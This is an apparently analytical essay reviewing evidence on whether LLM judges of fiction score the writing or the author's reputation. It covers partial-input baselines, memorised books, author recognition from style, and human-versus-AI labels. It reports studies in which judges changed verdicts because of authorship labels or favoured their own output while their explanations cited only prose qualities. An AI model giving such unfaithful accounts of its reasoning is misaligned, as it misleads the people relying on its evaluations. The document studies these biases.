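| Explanation | Source of the text-only score | Source of the title-only score | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and reputation coincide | The writing | Critics' opinions | Scores match story by story where critics judged well, and diverge for overrated or neglected stories |
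| Recognition | Remembered reputation | Remembered reputation | The match is closest for stories the judge can identify |
| Inference from category | A guess at the kind of story | A guess at the kind of story | Category averages match, but stories within a category don't |
| Default for unknown work | The writing | A standard score for anything unfamiliar | Title-only scores of unknown stories hardly vary, however good the stories are |
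| Leaked text | The writing | Part of the writing, because of an error in the materials | Scores match story by story even for unknown work, until someone fixes the error |

Wang and Zhou's optimistic interpretation in May was that quality and reputation coincide. This is quite plausible for much of the canon, and it would be good news for anyone who uses the judge on new work. It would be bad news for them if the judge were instead recognizing the stories. But both explanations predict equal averages for the canonical stories and some story-level agreement. To tell them apart, a researcher would need stories whose quality and reputation differ, or texts the judge cannot identify.

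A judge needs much less knowledge to score a story by its category than to recognize the story. If the text has a private detective, a corpse and clipped dialogue, the judge can guess that it comes from a crime magazine without knowing which story it is. It can make the same guess from the name of a crime writer. If it then gives the usual score for magazine fiction in both conditions, the averages will match even though it has assessed neither the story nor the story's own reputation.

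A simple mistake could let the title-only judge see some of the prose, for example if the researchers used a machine-written story's first line as its title. Plain-text books from Project Gutenberg usually open with the title and author, so the text-only judge would see both unless someone removed them. Nothing suggests that either mistake happened in SAGE, but the released materials should make it easy to check.

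More than one explanation may be true. The judge could recognise "The Metamorphosis", guess the category of an obscure pulp story, and fall back on a default for a machine-written one. The average over all 100 stories would not reveal such a mixture.

### The puzzle of the machine-written stories

Wang and Zhou base their argument against reputation retrieval on the 20 machine-written stories. The argument is strongest when it starts from the text-only condition. No critic has written about these stories, so the judge had no reputation to retrieve. It still scored them far below the pulp stories, and it must have based those scores on the texts. Since it used the same instructions for the other 80 stories, it is natural to assume that it scored them in the same way. Moreover, if the match between the conditions depended on reputation, it should break down for stories that have none, but it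 held for the machine-written stories too.

The claim about the text-only scores is largely right. Those scores are good evidence that the judge can score a story from its text, although it may have done so partly by detecting that a machine wrote the story. But they don't show that the judge scored famous stories the same way. Similarly, a student's unaided essay on an unseen poem doesn't prove that the student wrote an essay on *Hamlet* without relying on a study guide.

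The rest of the argument has a more serious problem. Wang and Zhou write that the identifiers of the machine-written stories "carry no literary signal", but that doesn't explain why the title-only judge gave those stories nearly the same low average as the judge that had read them.

A single default score for unknown work doesn't fit these results. Across both conditions, the machine-written stories scored about 0.8 points higher for emotion than for culture, whereas the gap was only about 0.2 points for canonical and pulp stories. If the two conditions differed by at most 0.09 points on each layer, the judge must have produced nearly the same gap without the texts. To do that with defaults, it would need a separate one for each layer, and each would have to fall very close to the text-only average by chance.

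It seems more likely that the judge inferred its ratings from the type of author. If it was given the name of a language model as the author, it could apply a generalisation that machine-written fiction handles emotion passably but lacks cultural and philosophical depth. It could apply the same generalisation in the text-only condition after recognising the style. Either this or leaked text would explain all three matches, but both would mean that the identifiers did carry information.

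The match between the title-only and text-only scores for these stories is poor evidence against reputation retrieval. If the identifiers carried a signal, Wang and Zhou's premise is false. If they carried none, the title-only scores had nothing to do with the particular stories, so the match is a coincidence and isn't evidence of how the judge read the texts. The match doesn't show whether the judge relied on reputation for Kafka or Lovecraft in either case.

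If the title-only judge gave every machine-written story the same default score on the cultural layer, all the variation in the published figures would have to come from the text-only condition. The standard deviation in that condition would then be about 0.88 (0.62 × √2), more than twice the 0.41 for canonical stories. That is possible, since Wang and Zhou deliberately mixed stories with high and low ratings. The released scores could show whether the title-only scores varied and, if so, what they varied with. Without the texts, a judge should not be able to tell the ten highly rated stories from the five poorly rated ones. If the title-only scores do separate them, some information about the texts probably reached the judge.

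### Whether a judge with the text still uses the title

Even if a future study found that title-only and text-only scores matched closely, story by story, it would not show what the judge does when it has both the text and the title, which is how many people would use it. Researchers have dealt with a very similar problem in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

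In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained one model on both sentences and another on only the hypothesis. The full model was right 88 percent of the time and the hypothesis-only model 70 percent, even though the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer. The hypothesis-only model did this well partly because the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use particular words when they wanted a contradiction. A model that gets only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline, and the title-only condition in SAGE is much the same idea.

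Although a partial-input baseline's success shows that a shortcut exists, its failure doesn't rule one out. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Only the pair of words gave away the answer, so a model needed both sentences to use the shortcut. Similarly, a famous name might have little effect on its own but lead a judge of fiction to see flat prose as deliberate restraint. A title-only condition would miss this effect.

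A model's success on partial input is only limited evidence that a model given the full input uses the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models given both sentences do so. They selected 600 examples that a partial-input or very simple model had answered correctly, then rewrote the other part so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this because it had her walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would give the same answer with either premise.

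The full model usually changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy was between 75 and 90 percent for most kinds of edit, though it fell to 42 percent when the answer changed from "neither" to "implies". So although the model could have ignored the premise, it mostly did not. Similarly, an LLM judge that can produce a plausible score from Kafka's name alone may still score the text when given one. Title-only results therefore cannot show whether the judge relies on the name when it also has the text.

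These were small models trained for one task, but the problem persists with large language models. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model reached 51 percent accuracy on a visual benchmark with ten answer options without seeing the question or the image. It also notes that a model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it has the full input.

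A model that succeeds without the full input may also have inferred the missing part rather than used a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options without the question and studied the reasoning of three of them. The models often tried to work out the question. On a set of school science questions, their guess at the question matched the real one 83 percent of the time when they then chose the right answer, but only 9 percent of the time when they chose a wrong one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore reports a shortcut only if models choose the right answer and fail to reconstruct the question.

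To make title-only scores easier to interpret, one could also ask the judge to describe what happens in "A Hunger Artist" after scoring it from its title and author. An accurate and detailed account would suggest that the judge had some memory of the story to draw on. If it could only say that Kafka is a major writer, the score would have to rest on his reputation. For a machine-written story that nobody has discussed, any accurate detail would suggest that the text had leaked to the judge.

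To find out whether a judge uses a cue, however, the experimenter has to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. Xu and Gao show why this matters for LLM judges. In one of their collections of agent records, the written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what it said, was right 99.7 percent of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, so that the rule would pick the wrong step. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training for the task, fell by at most 9 percentage points. Smaller models trained on the benchmark's own answers had scored almost perfectly before the change, and their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points.

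Every judge had access to the clue, but only the trained ones depended on it. Similarly, a fiction judge trained to predict prizes or upvotes from stories with the authors' names attached could learn to depend on those names, while a general-purpose model with the same knowledge of literature might give them little weight. The two judges could still produce similar title-only scores, and only a label swap would distinguish them.

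## Recognising a famous story from its text

A judge may recognise a famous story even without its title and author, as Wang and Zhou acknowledged in May. It can identify a story it memorised during training. It can also identify the author of a story that was not in its training data from the author's style.

### Memorised books and familiar styles

A model memorises a text mainly through repetition. To measure this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, trained their own models and inserted book passages and other texts into the training data from once to 256 times each. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole training set. Models could also forget a text that appeared early in training and never again. A model is therefore far more likely to memorise "The Metamorphosis", which many websites and anthologies carry, than a story that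 a magazine printed once in 1931.

Models can memorise some widely copied books almost in full. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave Meta's Llama 3 70B the first 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and let it continue from its own output, which closely matched the entire book. In a related test on 32 books, recall correlated at 0.5 with the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads, a website for readers. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire novels, nearly word for word, from a commercial model.

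A model can even summarise some books better from memory than from the text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that two models wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory. The summaries based on the text were better overall, but for a few works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the ones from memory were often better. A judge that scores such a work may be drawing on its memory even when the prompt contains the full text.

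A language model can sometimes recognise an author from a single sentence. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, gave a small model, Llama-3 8b, single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels published between 1839 and 1937. Without any training for the task, it named the right author for 33 percent of them. It was right for 88 percent of the sentences by Charles Dickens and 1.3 percent of those by Marie Corelli, a best-seller in her day. Hicke and Mimno took this as a sign that the model had memorised books, since they thought it unlikely to have a profile of every author's style. Part of the Dickens figure could also come from the model tending to answer "Dickens" for any Victorian sentence.

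The strongest current models can clearly recognise authors by their style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 206 stories and novel excerpts posted in September and October 2026 and asked Claude Fable 5.2 who wrote each one. The model had no web access and no list of candidates, and its training data ends in June, so it is very unlikely to have memorised the texts. It named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings, half of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4 percent of those by writers without a Goodreads profile. It was 93 percent confident that a new story in *The New Yorker* was by Joyce Carol Oates, citing sentences without a subject and menacing speech without quotation marks.

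Models can sometimes identify who wrote an unpublished text, too. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from about 500 words of her unpublished fantasy novel. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Both women have published a lot of other writing. When Piper tried passages by friends who hadn't, Claude failed to name them, although it sometimes named other people from the same circle.

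ChatGPT attributed Piper's novel to K.J. Parker, an established fantasy writer. A judge that mistakes a newcomer for a well-known author might also rate the newcomer's text higher because of that author's reputation.

How well a text-only condition works therefore depends on the judge. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that open-source models were ineffective at attributing texts when they were given no samples or descriptions of the candidates' writing. When Desai and colleagues tested models on anonymous peer reviews of scientific papers, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, did so 5 percent of the time. An experiment that prevented an older judge from recognising a story may not prevent a newer one from doing so.

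### Measuring recognition

To test whether a model recognises a story, researchers usually ask it for the title and author, have it fill in a masked character's name, or have it continue a passage. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) applied all three tests to short passages from 20 novels. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave the right title and author for 92 percent of the English passages but the right character name for only 39 percent. The models' accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, so guessing alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

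Asking for the author is probably the most useful of these tests for studying ratings, since a judge needs only a name to recall a reputation. The model's confidence also helps, as Fable 5.2 was right 87 percent of the time when it put its confidence at 25 percent or more on recently published texts. But a right answer could come from remembering the story or from knowing the style. A judge that answers wrongly may still take the text for a known work, because most of the errors in *OWL* named some other popular book.

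Asking a model to fill in a missing name is a stricter test, because many names would fit most sentences, but it often misses that a model recognises a text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) report that Llama-3 8b got an average of 4 percent of names right across 28 novels. It got none right for *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where GPT-4 had scored 42 percent. Yet a version of the same small model named the author of a third of Hicke and Mimno's sentences.

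Asking a model to continue a passage tests whether it has memorised the text verbatim, but developers train chat models not to reveal memorised text. The chat version of Llama 3.1 reproduced almost nothing of the nine books that Ma and colleagues tried, including *Alice*. After they trained it further on 500 passages from other books, it reproduced *Alice* at a rate of about 90 percent. The model had already memorised the text before this extra training, so a judge that continues a passage poorly may still have memorised the book.

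A fourth method is to read the reasoning that some models write before they give a score and look for the name of an author or work. Unlike the other three, this method examines the rating itself. But a model may recognise a story without mentioning it, and its stated reasons are unreliable. Piper found that Claude's explanations for naming her were often nonsense.

In a simpler test, Desai and colleagues gave models only a person's name and asked how familiar it was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer for 32 of the 34 stories by authors it had rated 2.5 or higher, and for none of the 91 stories by authors it didn't know. A researcher could use such ratings to pick authors the judge is unlikely to recognise before showing it any stories.

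### Whether recognition raises the score

A judge could recognise a story and still score only the writing. In *What is Good?*, Birger Moëll looked at whether recognition affects scores, using DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. He gave it 30 texts, five from each of six tiers: literary fiction, prestigious magazine journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forum posts. R1 scored each text out of 10 and guessed its tier, correctly for 24 of them.

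R1 named the author or the work in its reasoning for four of the five literary passages and two of the five pieces of magazine journalism, but never in the other four tiers. The recognised literary passages, from novels by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Kazuo Ishiguro and Virginia Woolf, averaged 9.5. The fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8. In the journalism tier, the recognised pieces averaged 8.5 and the others 8.0.

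R1 also moved George Orwell's essay "Shooting an Elephant" into the literary tier, after writing that it recognised Orwell's work immediately. Moëll suspects that reputation overrode the evidence of the text, though he grants that Orwell arguably belongs in that tier.

Comparing four passages with one can't settle much. R1 may have scored Baldwin's prose lower on its merits, or it may have recognised Baldwin without naming him. Moëll therefore tested R1 on five new passages that imitated the same authors' styles but had different characters and settings. In the Morrison imitation, for example, a barn remembers the screams it has heard. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8.

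Moëll concedes that the imitations are worse than the originals, so the gap of 1.5 points combines a difference in quality with any effect of recognition. The results for individual authors don't separate the two. In the first run, the imitations of García Márquez, Woolf and Ishiguro each scored 2 points below the original, while the Baldwin imitation matched its original, the one R1 hadn't recognised. A bonus for recognition would produce this pattern, but the Morrison imitation also matched its original, which R1 had recognised. The imitations probably varied a lot in quality, since their averages over the five runs ranged from 5.8 for Ishiguro to 9.0 for Morrison.

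The authors' reputations may have affected the imitations' scores. A model that can identify Oates from her syntax and subject matter might also associate a good imitation of Morrison with Morrison and score it accordingly. Moëll found no author's name in R1's reasoning about the imitations in the first run. He checked the later runs automatically, but he doesn't trust that check because a word like "nobel" was enough to trigger it.

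Moëll suggests that strong work by accomplished writers outside the canon would make a better comparison.

### What happens when famous passages get worse

The same paper has good evidence that recognition doesn't determine the score. Moëll took passages from *Beloved*, *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, *Mrs Dalloway*, *The Great Gatsby* and *1984* and rewrote each in six ways. *Beloved* begins "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." With simpler vocabulary, this became "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger." With all the changes at once, it became "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." R1 took off the following points, averaged over five runs.

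| Change to the passage | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All changes together | 5.64 |

The averages combine very different results for different authors. A neutral voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. A second model, Qwen QwQ, also deducted very little for simpler vocabulary and much more for changes to voice and structure, though Moëll ran it only once. The paper calculates its tiny p-values as if the 25 scores were independent, but they come from only five passages. Still, a loss of 5.6 points on a 10-point scale is hard to attribute to chance.

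A judge that scored purely by reputation would have kept giving high scores as long as it recognised the source. R1 probably did recognise at least some of the damaged versions. Its comment that the neutral version of Woolf had lost the immediacy "that defines the style" suggests that it recognised the original. Models can also recognise badly damaged text. In *OWL*, shuffling the words of passages from published translations lowered the rate of correct identification by only about 7 percentage points. Breaking up Fitzgerald's sentences leaves most of his words in place, so R1 could probably still recognise the source, yet it scored the broken-up version 6.2 points lower.

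This makes it very unlikely that R1, at least, scores stories by reputation alone, but reputation could still have a smaller effect. A judge could add a point to anything by Woolf and still take off five for bad prose. Recognition might also explain why simpler vocabulary lowered the score so little, if R1 still gave Morrison credit for words that were no longer there. Or it could make the losses larger, if the judge compares the damaged passage with a memorised original and marks it down for the difference.

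One could test this by making the same changes to unknown stories that start with similar scores. The famous passages should lose less than the unknown ones if recognition keeps their scores high, and more if the judge penalises departures from a text it has memorised.

Michel and colleagues tested more directly whether a model relies on memory or on the text when it works out which character speaks a line. They told Llama-3 8b the title and author of the novel but replaced the speaker's name in the passage with one that appears nowhere in the book. The model was relying on memory if it answered with the original name and on the passage if it gave the new one. Across the 28 novels, the model's accuracy on the unaltered task correlated at 0.52 with how often it followed the passage and at only 0.09 with how often it followed its memory. So a model may know a book and still rely mostly on the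 passage. They caution that larger models might rely on memory more. Identifying a speaker is also a much more definite task than judging quality.

### A preference for predictable text

A famous story might also get a higher rating because its text is predictable to the judge, even if the judge doesn't connect it to a name. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, based on the probability the model assigns to each next word, so predictable text has low perplexity. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites earlier findings that LLM judges rate low-perplexity text higher.

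A story the model has memorised has very low perplexity, however strange its first readers found it. A judge that favours low-perplexity text could therefore rate "The Metamorphosis" highly without identifying Kafka, and mark down an equally strange story by an unknown writer.

How much this matters for fiction is unclear. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges choosing between answers in different languages. The correlation between their preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether predictability explains why judges favour their own output. On coding problems, judges still clearly favoured their own output among the quarter of answers that were most predictable to them, so predictability can't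 be the whole explanation. Neither paper tested the effect on stories.

The preference isn't always a mistake, either. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) checked how well perplexity alone matches human ratings. On Hanna, a collection of machine-generated stories, it correlated with the ratings at 0.24, about as well as judges with a generic prompt (0.23). Judges with a full rubric reached 0.32. But an unexpected sentence in a story by an older language model is often incoherent, while an unexpected sentence by Kafka or a gifted newcomer may be the best on the page.

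### Ways to prevent recognition

Researchers can either choose stories that the judge won't recognise or disguise the ones it will.

A judge can't have memorised a story that appeared after its training data ends. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses this to build matched pairs of books. One pair is Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, and *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. In a rating experiment, pairs like this would keep the author the same while varying whether the judge had memorised the book. The books' quality would also vary, so the experiment would need many pairs and an independent measure of how good each book is. A strong judge would also recognise Collins as the author of both books. The experiment would have to use the date each text first appeared, not the date it was added to a collection,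 since Project Gutenberg adds old books every day.

Unpublished stories by little-known writers come closest to testing a judge on text alone, without any need to alter the stories. However, they can't be used to measure how much recognition adds to the score of a famous story. They also don't stay unfamiliar to models for long, because later models may train on them once someone puts them online.

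Changing the characters' names only partly hides a story. In *OWL*, masking the name in an English passage lowered the models' average identification rate from 64 to 34 percent, and a whole story contains far more clues than a short passage. For example, a story about a man who wakes up as an insect is easy to identify whatever his name is. New names can also change a story's apparent period, country or social class, and a judge of cultural detail, such as SAGE's, is supposed to notice those things.

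Showing the judge only an excerpt would probably make the author harder to recognise. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14 percent of the new stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000. But excerpts have a similar drawback, because the judge can't tell from one whether the plot holds together or the ending works.

Translation is a poor way to stop a judge from recognising a story. Srivastava and colleagues machine-translated their passages into six languages in which the novels had never appeared, including Yoruba and Tahitian, and GPT-4o still identified 69 percent of the translated passages. Translation also replaces the original's rhythm and word choice, so the judge scores the translator's prose.

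Paraphrasing within the same language has the same problem. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5 identified 32 of the 34 original stories by authors it was very familiar with, and still identified 27.5 after the rewriting, averaged over two versions of each. Moëll's results show that a passage can lose many points when its voice and sentence structure change. A paraphrased famous story could therefore lose much of its score even if the judge still recognised its author.

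## Labels that say a human or a machine wrote the text

A prompt can tell an LLM judge where a story came from, so the judge doesn't have to recognise it. The simplest label says that a human or a machine wrote the text. This kind of label suits swaps well because a judge that knows Kafka's work may spot a false Kafka byline, but would find it harder to disprove that an unnamed person wrote a story. In nearly all the experiments on literary texts, the same text did better with the human label.

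### Queneau against GPT-4

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial anecdote 99 times. A man on a bus quarrels with another passenger, and later a friend gives him advice about his clothes. One version is a sonnet, one is in Cockney, and one avoids the letter "e". For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. They gave it only Queneau's plainest version and a brief instruction about the style.

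Then 556 people and 13 language models compared the two versions and chose the one that better matched the target style. In one condition, they were told nothing about the authors. In another, they saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In the third, the labels were swapped. Each person judged five styles in a single condition, while each model judged all 30 styles three times in every condition. The table shows the percentage of choices for GPT-4's version.

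| Judges | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| Models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |

The shift is the figure for reversed labels minus the figure for true labels. Because the texts are the same in both conditions, any difference in their quality cancels out. A judge that ignored the labels would have a shift of 0, and one that always chose the passage with the human label would have a shift of 100. Averaged over the two labelled conditions, a judge that ignored the labels would choose the human-labelled passage half the time, whichever text it preferred. People chose it 57 percent of the time and models 67 percent.

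All 13 models shifted more than the people did as a group. Llama 4 Maverick shifted the least and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, the most. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to human work, or that models learn to associate "AI" with criticism because the two often appear together in training texts. They did not test either explanation. Part of the gap between models and people may also come from people skimming past the labels.

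Because one of the original labels named a celebrated author, Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment on models with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and again with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". Both versions produced shifts of about the same size, so saying only that a human or a machine wrote the text is enough to sway a model. They didn't repeat the experiment on people, whose 13.7-point shift may partly reflect respect for Queneau's name, although 69 percent of them said they were unfamiliar with the book.

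Some of the models may have recognised Queneau's text and so given less weight to the reversed labels, which would probably have made the shift smaller.

GPT-4's versions might also have been unusual, so a second study had 14 models each write all 30 exercises. The same models then judged each of the 420 results against Queneau's version. Across 17,596 judgements, they chose the machine's version 54.5 percent of the time without labels, 39.9 percent with true labels and 65.7 percent with reversed labels. The difference between true and reversed labels was 25.8 points overall, but for individual pairs of judge and writer it ranged from −6.7 to 70.

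A shift of this kind is a net figure, because verdicts that move away from the human label partly offset those that move towards it. In the second study, reversing the labels changed 32.5 percent of verdicts. The net shift was 25.8 points, so about 29 percent of verdicts must have moved towards the human label and about 3 percent away from it.

These results also make it more likely that models' names lowered some title-only scores in SAGE, if Wang and Zhou's prompt included them.

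### The same feature praised and faulted

The models also had to explain their choices. Queneau's science fiction exercise uses invented words such as "astrohelicoptering", while GPT-4's moves the bus journey to a space shuttle. When the labels were correct, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Queneau's version, praised its vocabulary for creating a new world and called GPT-4's details superficial. When the labels were reversed, it chose GPT-4's version, citing its plausible details, and wrote that words like "astrohelicoptering" distracted from the story.

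In the Cockney exercise, Wright spells out the accent phonetically and GPT-4 mostly relies on slang. Models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 judgements with true labels and in 35 of 39 with reversed labels, while people's choices moved by only 11.6 points. A critic could defend either version, since there is no single correct way to write Cockney, but a preference that changes with the label is not a judgement of the dialect.

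Judging the exercise without the letter "e" requires no taste, because anyone can check the rule by counting. Wright's translation never breaks it, and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29 percent of the time with true labels and 64 percent of the time when it was labeled as human. GPT-4o Mini even praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it 39 percent of the time with true labels and 18 percent of the time when it was labeled as human. With just over 30 people in each condition, that drop could be chance, but it gives no sign that the human label made people more lenient.

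To see how common such reversals are, Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second study. In each pair, the same judge discussed the same two texts, once with true labels and once with reversed labels. Three language models coded the arguments, and two human readers checked the method on 98 pairs. When a judge discussed formal rules in both explanations, it switched to using them in favour of the other text 30.1 percent of the time. Judges switched about as often on vocabulary and genre, but only 13.1 percent of the time on originality and 9.0 percent on clarity. For each criterion, between 85 and 97 percent of the switches favoured the text labelled as human.

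The judges gave their verdict first and their reasons afterwards. When the verdict stayed the same, the arguments almost never switched. The figures therefore describe how the judges justified a verdict, not how they reached it.

### Ratings of stories

In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) had models rate stories, a broader task than deciding which passage better fits a style. They used three Italian stories that ChatGPT wrote in the manner of Roald Dahl, including one about a very round prince whose father bans running. They told four models (ChatGPT 4, Gemini 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) that the author was a human, an AI, or both together. The models filled in a 19-item questionnaire on how enjoyable the story was, its literary value and whether it demeaned anyone. Each model did this 100 times for each combination of story and label, giving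 3,600 responses in total.

The models rated the same stories more favourably when the label credited a human, alone or with an AI, than when it credited only an AI. Adding an AI to the human author lowered ratings much less than replacing the human with an AI, which suggests that the absence of a human author lowers the rating. The many repetitions give precise averages for these three stories, but three stories by one model are a very small sample of fiction.

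For *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of stories from LitBench and added a line after each pair attributing each story to a human author, a large language model or an unknown source. They then swapped the two attributions without changing the order of the stories. GPT-4o chose the first story in 78 percent of pairs when that story had the human label and the second had the machine label. After the swap, it chose the first story in 62 percent, a shift of 16 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83 and 61 percent, a shift of 22 points. Both judges chose the first story more often, but this doesn't affect the shift because the order stayed the same.

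Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank human authors above language models and language models above unknown sources. The second difference is less certain. For stories, the advantage of a language model over an unknown source was 4 points for GPT-4o and 5 for Gemini. Even if every changed verdict had gone in the same direction, four changes would give a p-value of 0.13 and five would give 0.06, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

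They also labelled one story as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025. A follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), tested six judges with dates and human or machine labels, among other cues. The table gives its results for stories. The first two columns are shifts in percentage points, and the last is the share of explanations that mention who or what wrote the stories.

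| Judge | Human over machine | 2025 over 1950 | Mentions of the source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 0 |

All six judges preferred stories labelled as human-written, but by very different amounts. The shift was 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Changing the dates must have altered at least 71 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts. Qwen3 shifted 74 points towards stories labelled as the work of an "educated" author, while labels for the author's gender had little effect on any judge.

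### Explanations that leave the label out

None of the explanations in *The Silent Judge* mentioned the labels. The judges justified their choices by citing qualities of the writing, such as clarity or fluency, even where the label had evidently changed the verdict. Explanations in the follow-up hardly ever mentioned a human or machine label either.

The judges mentioned some other labels much more often for some kinds of text than for others. When they compared answers to factual questions, Gemma mentioned the dates in 46 percent of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57 percent. For stories, the figures were 0 and 5 percent.

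Mentioning a label didn't stop it from affecting the verdict. Gemma and Qwen3 still shifted by 37 and 32 points towards the newer factual answers. They also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25 and 46 percent of their explanations when comparing factual answers, but this label barely affected their verdicts. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor measure of the label's influence.

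The judge's explanations don't mention the labels, which Marioriyad and colleagues regard as a failure to give the true reasons for a verdict. This is correct but incomplete, because their prompt invited the omission. It told the judge to choose first and then briefly explain why the chosen text was better. Being written by a human doesn't make a story better written, so a judge that took the question literally would discuss the prose. Whatever the cause, an editor who reads such explanations will find sensible remarks about pacing and imagery, but nothing to indicate that a different label would have produced a different verdict.

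### Labels on other kinds of text

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested labels on non-literary text, using answers to 150 health questions, some written by professionals and some by GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, 40 people gave an average trust rating of 3.80 to answers labeled as human and 3.67 to answers labeled as AI. All eight models tested also gave higher ratings to answers with the human label. Yet both people and models gave higher ratings to the answers that GPT-4o had actually written.

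Sun and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in several open models. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer did, especially when the label was "human". The models were less certain of their ratings when the label was "AI". This fits the idea that models use the label as a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that attention to the label caused the change in ratings.

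Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Label Over Logic?* when they asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People rated the fallacious comments about 3.4 out of 5 when the label was "human" or "human with AI assistance", and 2.4 to 2.6 with other labels or none. The models' ratings changed little with the label.

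The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. What the judges were asked probably matters more. Asking how far to trust a health answer gives the judge a reason to consider its source, whereas a fallacy can be found in the text itself. Most ratings of fiction are more like the question about trust, since nothing in a story proves that its characters are convincing. But a definite feature to check only helps if the judge checks it, as the exercise without the letter "e" shows.

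A machine label can also raise a score if it names the judge itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models rate sets of 20 story ingredients, such as events and settings, that models had picked from a list of 200. The sets contained no prose, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. They rated the same sets 0.43 points higher out of 7 when the prompt called a set "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to "another language model". All ten judges showed this gap, but it arose in different ways. Compared with its ratings without labels, GPT-5.5 marked down sets labelled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked up sets labelled as its own. However, a Claude judge in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) preferred texts labelled as a rival's.

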